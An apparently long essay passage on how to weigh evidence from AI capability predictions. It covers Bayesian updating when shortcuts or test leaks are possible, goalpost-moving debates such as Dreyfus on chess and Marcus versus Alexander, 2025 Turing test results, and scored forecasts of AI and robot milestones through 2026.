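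Test writers can easily add a marker string, a long random sequence of letters and digits, to every file and ask developers to discard any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it almost certainly trained on a page that included the string. This method works only if developers cooperate and people who copy the questions also copy the string. Somebody who retells a puzzle on social media won't include it, so a model that can't complete the string may still have seen every question in the test.

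## Reading the result and changing the test

When AI does a task that somebody said it couldn't do, the answer may have leaked, so the success should count for less, but still for something. Bayes' rule gives the amount. The new odds on a view are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if that view is right divided by its probability if the rival view is right.

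Suppose a skeptic gives AI a 5% chance of doing a task by the deadline, and a proponent of fast progress gives it 60%. An onlooker thinks the skeptic is three times as likely to be right, so the odds for the proponent are 1:3. Then AI does the task. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5, or 12, so the odds become 12:3, or 4:1. The onlooker's probability for the proponent's view rises from 25% to 80%.

That calculation leaves out shortcuts and leaks. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI will succeed at the task through one of these, whoever is right about AI. The probability of success is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 43%, on the skeptic's view, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76%, on the proponent's. The ratio drops to about 1.8 and the onlooker's odds rise only to about 0.6:1, so the onlooker still leans towards the skeptic.

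| Result | Probability if the skeptic is right | Probability if the proponent is right | Likelihood ratio | New odds for the proponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no shortcut possible | 5% | 60% | 12 | 4:1 |
| Success, 40% chance of a shortcut | 43% | 76% | 1.8 | 0.6:1 |
| Failure, no shortcut possible | 95% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.14:1 |
| Failure, 40% chance of a shortcut | 57% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.14:1 |

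The possibility of a shortcut doesn't change how strong a failure is as evidence, because a system that failed evidently had no shortcut to use. Bad prompts do make a failure weaker evidence. If there is a 30% chance that the testers would write prompts so bad that any system would fail, the ratio for a failure with no shortcut possible rises from 0.42 to 0.60, and the odds fall only to 0.2:1.

The onlooker can get a more accurate ratio than the blended 1.8 by finding out how the system did the task. If there was no shortcut, the ratio is 12. If there was a shortcut that would have worked whichever side was right, the success is no evidence for either side.

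### Why overrated tasks fall first

In this example, a success raises the chance that the task had a shortcut from 40% to 78%. The tasks AI has done are a biased sample of the tasks people thought were hard. Yudkowsky calls this adverse selection in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. People are unsure how much thought a task needs, so the first impressive tasks AI does will be those whose difficulty people most overestimated.

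Suppose experts list ten tasks they think require general intelligence, and they are wrong about two. Until somebody builds a system with general intelligence, AI can do only those two. Anyone who judges the list by these first two successes will conclude that the experts knew nothing, although they were right about the other eight.

In the game of nim, a shortcut can completely replace the looking ahead that the game seems to require. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) describes a 1951 computer called Nimrod that won without considering any future moves.

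Its method was to split each row into powers of two and cancel equal powers in pairs. For example, rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches split into 2 + 1, 4, and 4 + 1. The 4s and the 1s cancel, which leaves a 2. Taking two matches from the row of three leaves rows of 1, 4 and 5, where everything cancels. A player who always leaves such a position wins. A spectator who had thought nim needed foresight should have concluded that it doesn't, and hardly changed their view of computers.

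Yudkowsky takes the same view of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He thinks people learned mostly about chess from its victory, because its techniques were hard to apply to anything else. Some people had thought that beating the champion would require progress towards AGI.

He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He thought DeepMind had applied fairly general methods to a single game, so he concluded that existing techniques would go further than he had expected. He also lowered his opinion of the human brain, because he would have expected Go to show human learning at its best. Two months after his essay, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which supported his view of AlphaGo by using one learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules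 alone.

Deep Blue was a little closer to later AI than this contrast suggests. Martin and Williams point out that it stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that strong players had won with from the same position. They liken this store to an early LLM, which is a stretch because the store helped only in positions that somebody had already reached, while an LLM can continue a text that nobody has written before.

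Yudkowsky admits that after any success short of AGI, someone can argue that the task was easier than people had thought. Skeptics can make this argument more credible by describing in advance a shortcut an AI might use, as Davis did when he explained how an LLM might answer his eclipse question by matching it to a sentence about eclipses.

AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it, which they call the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which had been a stand-in for thinking but suddenly mattered less after 1997. The article also cites Hofstadter's view that people dismiss a skill as mechanical when machines acquire it, to keep humans special. Yudkowsky replies that the researchers' complaint overlooks adverse selection, and that the downgrade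 is often correct. Both explanations can be true of the same person, so the best evidence is what that person said before the machine succeeded.

### New tests and moved goalposts

There are good reasons to replace a test. The psychologist Pinker, defending Marcus and Davis, argues that it makes no sense in science to settle on one benchmark for a question "once and for all", because researchers need more sensitive instruments as they learn more and new theories compete.

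Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success after seeing the result, in either side's favour. People can do this without noticing. A skeptic who had put the chance of a shortcut at 40% might decide after a success that it must have been 95%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.03, so the skeptic can keep believing what they believed before. Raising the estimate is reasonable if somebody has examined the system and found the shortcut, but not if the success is the only reason for raising it.

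Three questions help to tell a fair revision from a moved goalpost:

- Did the speaker state the limit before the result?
- Does the new test follow from the same theory as the old one?
- Did the speaker admit the failed prediction and become less sure of the theory?

### What people predicted about chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that with two years to go, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". It took forty years, so Dreyfus was right about Simon's deadline, though he has a reputation for saying that computers would never play good chess.

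Dreyfus also caught the proponents exaggerating their results. In 1958 Simon and two colleagues announced a program that played chess, and by 1959 a philosopher was saying that machines were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Martin and Williams trace how journalists turned this loss into a story that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Dreyfus's own loss to an MIT chess program in 1967 made the story more appealing.

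The day after Deep Blue's victory, Dreyfus appeared on television with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett said it was time for the skeptics "to start moving the goal posts" and that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus answered that he had said from the beginning that computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess.

Neither of them described the 1965 paper accurately. It says that a computer could in principle calculate chess out completely, but by a famous estimate there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, so this could not be done in practice. The paper also lists chess and Go as "uncomputable games", says that digital computers can have only a little success with activities of that kind, and says that significant progress must wait for an entirely different sort of computer. Deep Blue was a digital computer. It searched selectively, using rules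 of thumb about which positions were good, an approach that Dreyfus had argued would not get far. On television he defended only the part of his view that had held up.

If Dennett had accused Dreyfus of retreating from chess to language, Dreyfus could fairly have replied that his 1965 paper already placed riddles, ill-defined problems and the translation of ordinary language further out of reach than chess, and called them totally intractable for digital computers. His test for language then stayed the same for decades. LLMs run on digital computers and translate well, which is strong evidence against his theory because he had committed himself so clearly.

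According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the chess master David Levy made a more modest chess prediction in 1968, betting that no computer would beat him in the next ten years, and he won. His win showed very little about the longer term. In 1984 a panel of experts still couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, and Deep Blue did so 13 years later.

Hofstadter made the bolder claim in a passage headed "Speculation" in his 1979 book, which Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Programs might come to beat anyone at chess, Hofstadter wrote, but they would be programs of general intelligence, liable to get bored and ask to talk about poetry. Davis thought this far-fetched even in 1979. After Deep Blue showed that it could beat Kasparov, Hofstadter admitted that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised that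 it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

That concession was real, but it concerned only chess. Someone who has misjudged what chess requires should also trust their own judgement less, and allow a larger chance that the next task they name has a shortcut. Hofstadter seems to have learned this by 2011, when he warned Davis that clever engineers would find tricks for Winograd schemas.

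Kasparov's change of mind is harder to defend. In 1989 he said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books in the world. After losing to Deep Blue, he wrote that it was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, and that it had always been only a matter of time before computers surpassed humans at chess. He may well have been right about Deep Blue. But while he expected to win, he had treated a computer's victory at chess as proof of much broader abilities, and he later wrote as though the outcome had never been in doubt.

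### Strings and phenomena

Alexander and Marcus have argued about moved goalposts since June 2022, when Alexander described a cycle in *My Bet*. Someone releases a new AI, and a critic, usually Marcus, shows it failing at trivial tasks and says those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then does the tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

Alexander had rerun Marcus's old questions on a newer version of GPT-3. One asked how many trophies are on a table after somebody puts down two and then another. Of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. It scored 4.5 out of 6 on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander also tried a variation of each GPT-2 question, in case OpenAI had corrected the model's answers to Marcus's examples by hand.

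He cautioned that this didn't prove Marcus wrong. He gave the example of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If a critic complained that ELIZA restarts the conversation when someone says "Hello" partway through, a programmer could fix that, and the critic could still truthfully say that the new version had no real intelligence.

Marcus answered in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that it matters whether "the general phenomena" recur, not whether a model still fails on the "specific strings" he and Davis had tried. He is right, but a fair test of the phenomenon requires new questions of the same kind, which Alexander had tried to supply.

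Davis had a better objection, which was that Alexander had retested only questions the old model got wrong, so he could find improvement but not decline. A model that randomly gets such questions right half the time would, on a second attempt, correctly answer about three of the six it had failed, without having improved. When Davis ran the full set of questions from his and Marcus's critique of GPT-3, he found a smaller improvement, and some answers had got worse.

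Marcus has a good record of stating beforehand what AI could not do. He says that his criteria are all in *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book he wrote with Davis before they had heard of GPT-2. One task in his bet with Brundage, following a new film, is a version of a challenge he set in 2014. He also offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting full access to GPT-4. GPT-4's contradictory answers about eclipses suggest that they would have won.

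Marcus does less well on changing his mind. He granted that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but saw "zero qualitative change". If GPT-2's failure to count trophies was evidence that it lacked understanding, then a later model's success at the same kind of question must be evidence of understanding, even if Marcus thinks it is weak. The rule for updating requires a person's belief before a test to equal the average of their possible beliefs after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example with a 40% chance of a shortcut, success raises the proponent's estimate from 25% to 37%, failure lowers it to 12%, and the weighted average is 25%.

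### The 2025 exchange

After GPT-4o produced all five scenes in the picture bet, Alexander drew a much broader conclusion on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that every time people had said AI could never do something without "real understanding", AI had gone on to do it with better pattern matching. He sees no fundamental difference between understanding and pattern matching, and thinks people use "understanding" to mean matching patterns as deep as those humans can match.

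"Every time" leaves out the tasks that AI hasn't done yet, and his own post contained one. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. The model couldn't get it quite right. His account of understanding is also very hard to refute, because he can describe any success as matching deeper patterns.

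Marcus conceded the bet and accused Alexander of a motte-and-bailey argument, which means proving a modest claim and then celebrating as though one had proved an ambitious one. The charge is fair, because Alexander's post begins by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but the terms required three scenes out of five. A winner can move the goalposts by inflating the conclusion after the result, just as a loser can by making the test harder.

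Marcus's explanation of the success is less convincing. He argued that the descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, and that the system did worse on descriptions nobody had discussed. But he also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scene that was not in the bet, a scientist at a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. A reader who tried altered versions of his older examples got a good picture of a horse riding a cowboy. Training on the five published descriptions can't explain those results. By mid-2025 the system had evidently become much better at matching ordinary details to the right subject.

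The new failures Marcus cited mostly involved unusual parts, such as a bear with three heads. They follow from his theory about compositionality, and he says that he and Davis had often raised such errors. But the famous failures of 2022 were about which object had which property, and Marcus gave little weight to the improvement on those.

Alexander has a rival explanation for the remaining errors. He thinks the model is like a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, though he admits that the model has the text in front of it throughout. Testers could compare the two explanations by asking for each of Marcus's five characters in a separate picture. If GPT-4o draws the bear correctly on its own but not with the other characters, the problem is the length of the description. If it can't draw the bear correctly on its own either, Marcus has found a more specific failure.

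Four failures in a row on the whole scene don't settle this. A system that drew each character correctly four times in five, independently, would get all five right only a third of the time, and would fail four times running about one time in five. (GPT-4o probably did worse than that, since it made three errors in the first picture alone.)

Marcus ended by predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander invited anyone who disagreed with him to bet.

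### A victory claimed too early

Alexander's predictions should be judged the same way. He expected problems like DALL-E 2's to go away within a few months. By his own later scoring, AI took two and a half years to reach the bet's pass mark. He won the bet, but his original forecast was wrong, and he quotes it in his victory post without saying so.

He claimed victory prematurely in September 2022. His claim would have made the forecast correct, but he had counted a robot in a hat as a farmer, which changed the test in the optimist's favour. He accepted the graders' verdict, however, and wrote in 2025 that they had been right to reject the earlier pictures.

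### After the Turing test

In 2025, LLMs passed a controlled version of the Turing test, the most famous test of AI. Jones and Bergen (2026) give the final account of the study in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Some of the AI systems were prompted to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. A later experiment used fifteen-minute games.

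| AI system | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with the persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% | Not tested |

A system passed if interrogators were no better than chance at telling it from a person. This was stricter than Turing's 1950 forecast that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average interrogator roughly 30% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 exceeded that rate even without the persona. Anyone who had predicted that no machine would pass for a person in a five-minute chat was wrong. The need for a good prompt doesn't change this, since a claim about what AI can do allows the best prompt available.

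The study's results are good evidence that the test measures intelligence poorly. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model cleverer. ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, partly because some interrogators found it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. One of the best reasons they gave for choosing a witness as the human was that it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making human mistakes.

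*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) sorts reactions to the Turing test result into three camps: LLMs have passed and therefore show signs of thinking, they have passed but are not intelligent, or they haven't passed. People in the second camp look most like they are moving the goalposts, and some of them may be. But Levesque had proposed Winograd schemas as a replacement for the test more than a decade earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* includes computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that the test reflects human assumptions more than intelligence, which she had published in 2024, before the result. Levesque and Mitchell can dismiss the result without changing their standard, but someone who treated the test as the mark of a thinking machine until 2025 should explain why they no longer do.

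Proponents should be consistent too. Anyone who now takes GPT-4.5's 73% with the persona as proof of human-level intelligence should say whether they would have taken its 36% without the persona as proof that the model lacked it.

People who deny that LLMs have passed usually want stricter conditions. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the LLM for a person. The paper calls claims of a pass premature. But it tested GPT-4, and interrogators in the San Diego study also easily spotted its successor, GPT-4o, when it had no persona. GPT-4's failure doesn't refute another model's pass, but it does show that only certain models pass, with certain prompts.

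Finnish researchers made the test harder by moving the conversation into their own language and culture, which they expected to help the human judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had registered their criterion in advance and acknowledged that the result went against their expectation. A system passes this kind of test when the judges do not do significantly better than chance, so a smaller experiment is easier to pass. With only 36 games, the pass is weak evidence. Even if judges could pick out the machine 60% of the time, a test of this size would usually find no significant difference from chance.

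Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers, and conversations lasting an hour or more. Skeptics who think the machines passed by being charming can predict now how often interrogators should spot them under these conditions.

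## How these predictions have turned out

People remember the skeptics who were badly wrong, such as Hofstadter on chess programs, but hardly anyone remembers a correct prediction that a machine would fail. The best-known predictions have had mixed results. Alexander won his bet about pictures and Caplan will probably lose his about exams, while the Winograd prediction held for its two years and Marcus is ahead in his bet with Brundage. But people talk about these cases because they make good stories, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. Complete lists of predictions written in advance are better evidence because they include the dull ones as well as the embarrassing ones.

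### What GPT-4 would not do

In August 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released GPT-4, a user of the forum LessWrong started the thread *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* (2022). People posted dozens of predictions, and some returned in 2023 to test them on GPT-4 or on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on a version of it. For these ten predictions, people stated how confident they were.

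| GPT-4 would be unable to | Confidence | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Play an unfamiliar board game as complex as chess as well as a human beginner | 90% | Nobody reported a full test |
| Say today's date | 90%, soon cut to 80% | Wrong, and the predictor conceded |
| Recognise a figure, letter or number drawn with typed characters | 85% | Mostly held: very roughly 20% right |
| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Held, in the predictor's judgement |
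| Explain how chess would change if pawns could first move up to six squares | 70% | Arguably wrong |
| Reverse a short piece of text | 65% | Wrong, and the predictor conceded |
| Reliably count how often a word occurs in a sentence, beyond single digits | Over 60% | Nobody reported a test beyond single digits |
| Play a game such as Battleship consistently well | Over 75% | No reported result |
| Beat the predictor, a self-described bad player, at chess | 92% | No reported result |
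| Solve a maze drawn with typed characters | 97% | Tried, but no stated result |

Five of the ten predictions have some sort of result. If the stated confidences were right, about one of those five should have failed. Two clearly did, and the one about pawns may have too. At those confidences, and assuming the predictions were independent, two or more would fail about 30% of the time, and three or more about 7%. GPT-4 was therefore probably somewhat better than these people expected, but the results don't show that they were badly overconfident. The failures were also probably not independent, since one unexpectedly good model could make several predictions fail at once, which further weakens the evidence of overconfidence.

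Shortly before GPT-4 came out, the person who had predicted trouble with reversing text restated the claim as a failure to *consistently* reverse about 80 to 100 characters without help from a program. GPT-4 then correctly reversed a sentence of nearly 80 characters, and Bing Chat reversed several, although one of its attempts had two errors. The predictor quickly conceded that the prediction was wrong, though they could have asked for more attempts to test consistency.

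The prediction about the date failed because OpenAI puts the current date in the hidden instructions that come before the user's question, so the model only has to repeat it. A second person who made the same prediction had written beforehand that they would find this sort of fix totally uninteresting. Both predictions were wrong as worded, but if the two people meant that a model can't know the date from its training, they were right, though this didn't need testing.

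Some of the tests were also faulty. To check a prediction about counting, users asked GPT-4 how many times "all" occurs in a sentence about lice and mice. It answered correctly, but the count was five and the prediction had excluded single-digit numbers, so this did not test the prediction. Another user tried an invented game with four pebbles on a two-by-two grid, in which each player removes one pebble or two neighbouring ones and whoever takes the last pebble wins. GPT-4 answered that the first player could always win. Somebody later reran the question and reported that the model now solved it, but it had given the same wrong answer with a better explanation. In fact, the second player can always win by answering the first move with one that leaves either no pebbles or two at opposite corners.

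One prediction had no number attached, and nobody could settle whether it was right. The predictor invented a café review that praised the tea and the service but mentioned in passing that the place was "entirely full of bees", and expected the model to ignore the bees in its next review. GPT-3 did ignore them. GPT-4 wrote four more reviews, and three mentioned the bees as a quirky or interesting touch. A person might have been more alarmed, but other users thought the original read like a joke, or that a later customer might have found no bees, so GPT-4's reviews could be what a sensible reader would write.

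One participant complained that nearly everybody had chosen tasks LLMs are bad at because of how they are built, and compared this to "judging a bird for being bad at swimming". This person preferred a prediction about something an LLM should be good at, writing a five-page story that a human judge could not pick out from published ones. That prediction may have held up longer than most of the others. *Current Limitations of LLMs*, an essay from July 2026, still describes AI prose as so formulaic that the detection company Pangram can claim to flag only one human text in 10,000 by mistake. But software recognising AI prose doesn't prove that a human judge would, so this prediction is also unresolved.

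Hardly anyone seems to have rerun the other tasks on the models of 2026. The people who made the predictions were predicting what one model would do, and they lost interest once that model was out of date. The closest thing to a rerun is ARC-AGI-3, in which GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar video games without instructions. Those games are far simpler than chess, but after that result few people would give a 90% chance that a model would fail at a new board game.

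### Marcus's old examples

The questions that Marcus reported GPT-2 and GPT-3 getting wrong form a second list. Alexander's reruns in 2022 suggest that anyone predicting AI would keep getting these particular questions wrong would have been mistaken about most of them within about two years, though Davis found less improvement. Marcus did not count this as a loss, because he had offered the questions as examples of a general weakness.

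Marcus (2024) reviewed about twenty statements from his own 2022 article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He judged most of them still true and a few still open, and found none that had failed, though he said he would slightly soften the article's title.

A score like that is better evidence about the statements than about AI. The statement that machines "frequently succumb to stupid errors" would be true at almost any error rate. Others are that LLMs are prone to making things up and that machines are a long way from genuinely understanding language. These could all be right, and a company about to rely on an LLM would want to know them, but even an enormous improvement between 2022 and 2024 could not have made them false. The claim that AI had not replaced a single radiologist is much better, because one replacement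 at one hospital would have refuted it. The claim about self-driving cars can also be checked, and he graded himself too generously on it. He wrote that there was still no commercial rollout, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

Marcus does better when he gives a number and a date. Early in 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would be able to do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Taylor scored this as correct, since AI could do perhaps one. Many people in the industry had expected Marcus to be wrong.

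### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, published predictions on Planned Obsolescence about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder tasks in the same areas. If those odds were right, AI should be able to do about four of the first five and one of the second five by then. She scored the tasks there on 13 August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

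| Area | About 80% likely | In August | About 20% likely | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon, or a similar game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute story from one paragraph | Very close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
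| Designing games | Make a simple story game as good as the worst that people buy | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a much-admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Arguable |

The Olympiad result is the clearest. In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard, but none solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In July 2026 several systems scored 42 out of 42. The result needed no interpretation, because the organisers set the problems after Cotra made her forecast and she did not write the marking scheme.

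The Pokémon prediction was harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps and several months of play, longer than a ten-year-old would tolerate. Fable finished a remake in about 50 hours the next month, which Cotra thought was close to a child's time. She added that a child's brain does far more computing than the model, so the model learned the game more efficiently by that measure. The standard, "at least as well as a typical ten year old", leaves unclear whether to count hours, moves or computation. People also disagreed about playing style. The essay *Current Limitations of LLMs* faults GPT-5 for winning *Pokémon Red* by training one creature until it could beat everything, but a reader replied in the comments that the fastest human players do the same.

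Nobody had publicly shown an AI organising a children's party from start to finish. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone writing it up, Sol thought it had not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She wrote that all the necessary parts seemed to exist, but that setting them up might take more work and money than anybody wants to spend on a child's party. She was much surer that AI had not yet planned an entire wedding, because there is obvious money in doing so and she expected she would have heard about the first one.

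In *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which the player fights through a tower of monsters, AI agents with software written specially for the game won six of ten attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 attempts two levels higher. In January Cotra compared AI with "a top player", but in August she compared it with a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is an easier standard. This small change didn't affect the result, because AI was well short of both standards, but if AI had met only the easier one, she would have had to say which one counted.

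The prediction about writing a research paper is the one people are most likely to dispute. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with software checking the proofs. Cotra announced that the forecast had failed, but several readers replied that the agents still couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. She then called the result ambiguous but said the forecast had failed in spirit, since she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. That month Litt conceded his own bet about AI-written papers because of similar results, with a similar reservation. "Write a paper" had seemed precise in January because nobody expected AI to prove such results before it could explain them well.

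Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her August scores support this for mathematics, but much less for other areas. There, with more than four months left before her 31 December deadline, AI had done two or three of the five tasks she considered likely, and it was debatable whether it had done one of the unlikely ones. That is about what an accurate forecaster would expect by then. The final count could still change in either direction.

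She has also overestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In December 2024 she forecast a set of scores for the end of 2025, and nearly all were too high. The exception was FrontierMath, where AI scores jumped from about 2% to 24% roughly a week after she registered her forecast. But she underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue. She expected it to grow from $4.5 billion a year to $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion, although the starting figure may have been too low.

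### What groups expected

Single forecasters can be unlucky or eccentric, so forecasts from larger groups are useful too. In a 2016 survey, 352 machine-learning researchers forecast when AI would be able to do particular tasks. This is the same survey in which the wording moved one forecast by more than seventy years. The researchers' combined forecast gave AI even odds of folding laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, writing a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and routinely producing theorems fit for top mathematics journals by about 2060.

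The researchers' prediction for the essay was too late, since GPT-4 was getting A's in university exams in 2023. Their prediction for the theorems also looks several decades too late, however the argument about Cotra's research paper is settled. But their prediction for laundry was too early, since robots still didn't fold it reliably in 2022. The researchers put the tasks in the wrong order, even though Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that handling objects is harder for machines than reasoning.

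In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records at predicting world events. One question was whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at about 2% and the experts at about 9%, and AI reached the gold standard that July. (It was also one of the seven milestones that Barnett and Besiroglu had bet against.)

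A single result can't show that 2% was unreasonable, since about one in fifty events given that probability should happen. It does favour the experts' forecast, which gave the event about four times the probability. Skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't carry over to this question. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will go on much as before, but that habit may have hurt them here.

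### Optimists who were wrong

By contrast, nine of the twelve predictions about 2025 that Taylor collected and scored failed because they expected too much of AI, and one failed because it expected too little. Marcus's skeptical prediction was correct, and one about training methods was partly right.

Some of the nine predictions were not close. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, which he defined as AI that could prove theorems in a proof-checking language as well as he can. Someone else expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Another person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best model scored 37.2%.

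One forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but in November 2026 Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, eleven months after the forecast's deadline. Alpöge guided the work throughout.

Taylor warns that her sample is biased, because striking predictions about the next year come mostly from people who expect striking progress, and not from those who think 2025 will be much like 2024. The nine failed predictions in her sample therefore show that the most striking short-term predictions are usually wrong, but not that optimists usually are.

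The only skeptical prediction that failed was Taylor's own. In 2023 an LLM couldn't write a sequence of exactly 20 words in which two words appeared twice in a row and two appeared three times in a row. She thought that a later model might manage that exact task, but that it would probably still fail at "something nearby that's easy for humans" in 2025. She scored this prediction as false and wrote that she had underestimated reasoning models. Strictly, somebody would have had to search for nearby tasks to know whether it was false. She didn't try to find one, though a single odd variation could easily have let her defend the prediction.

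Some optimists have corrected themselves too. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, included an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research and programming in early 2025. After it was published, a METR study found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has since said its estimate was too high. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* graded predictions from an annual industry report. The report correctly predicted that a workshop or conference would accept a paper written by AI, but its prediction that a video game built around generative AI would become a hit was wrong.

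In another forecast from Taylor's collection, Julian Schrittwieser expected AI to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, but he did not state how often it had to succeed. According to *Current Limitations of LLMs*, the best model METR had measured by July completed half of the tasks that take a person about 17 hours, 80% of those that take about three hours, and 99% of those that take four minutes. His forecast was therefore right by a wide margin if a 50% success rate is enough, but wrong if the required rate is 80%.

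### The dishwasher

The other prediction from the 2017 panel, that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, held easily for its two years. It has also lasted far longer than the one about Winograd schemas, which would have failed if it had covered a third year. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu included a stricter version in their bet, requiring an error rate below 1%. They lost the bet on other milestones, but no robot is known to have met this one by the deadline of 1 January 2026.

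A few weeks after that deadline, the American company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, the robot carried out 61 actions in a row over four minutes with nobody controlling it, shutting a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands were full. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says that the robot learned whole-body movement from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, and that this replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

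Taken at face value, the video refutes the claim that no robot can do this, but it doesn't meet the terms of the 2022 bet. Figure gave no error rate, didn't say how many attempts the footage took, and didn't show the robot in a second kitchen. The dishes were also plastic, so the video hardly tests whether the robot can avoid breaking them, which was half of what the panellist had said.

Robots in customers' homes were much less capable. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began sending humanoid robots to clean people's flats in 2026. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes an October visit during which people at the company's headquarters, a few miles away, operated the robots. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that on a first visit to another customer, the robot struggled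 with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. One of Tau's founders said that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help, but to make a bed or fold laundry it copied a human pilot's movements.

A person can clean a flat by operating one of these robots, so its arms and claws are roughly good enough for the work. Most of what is missing is software that can do the pilot's job. But some of the clumsiness must come from the body or the controls, because the robot knocked things over even when a person was operating it.

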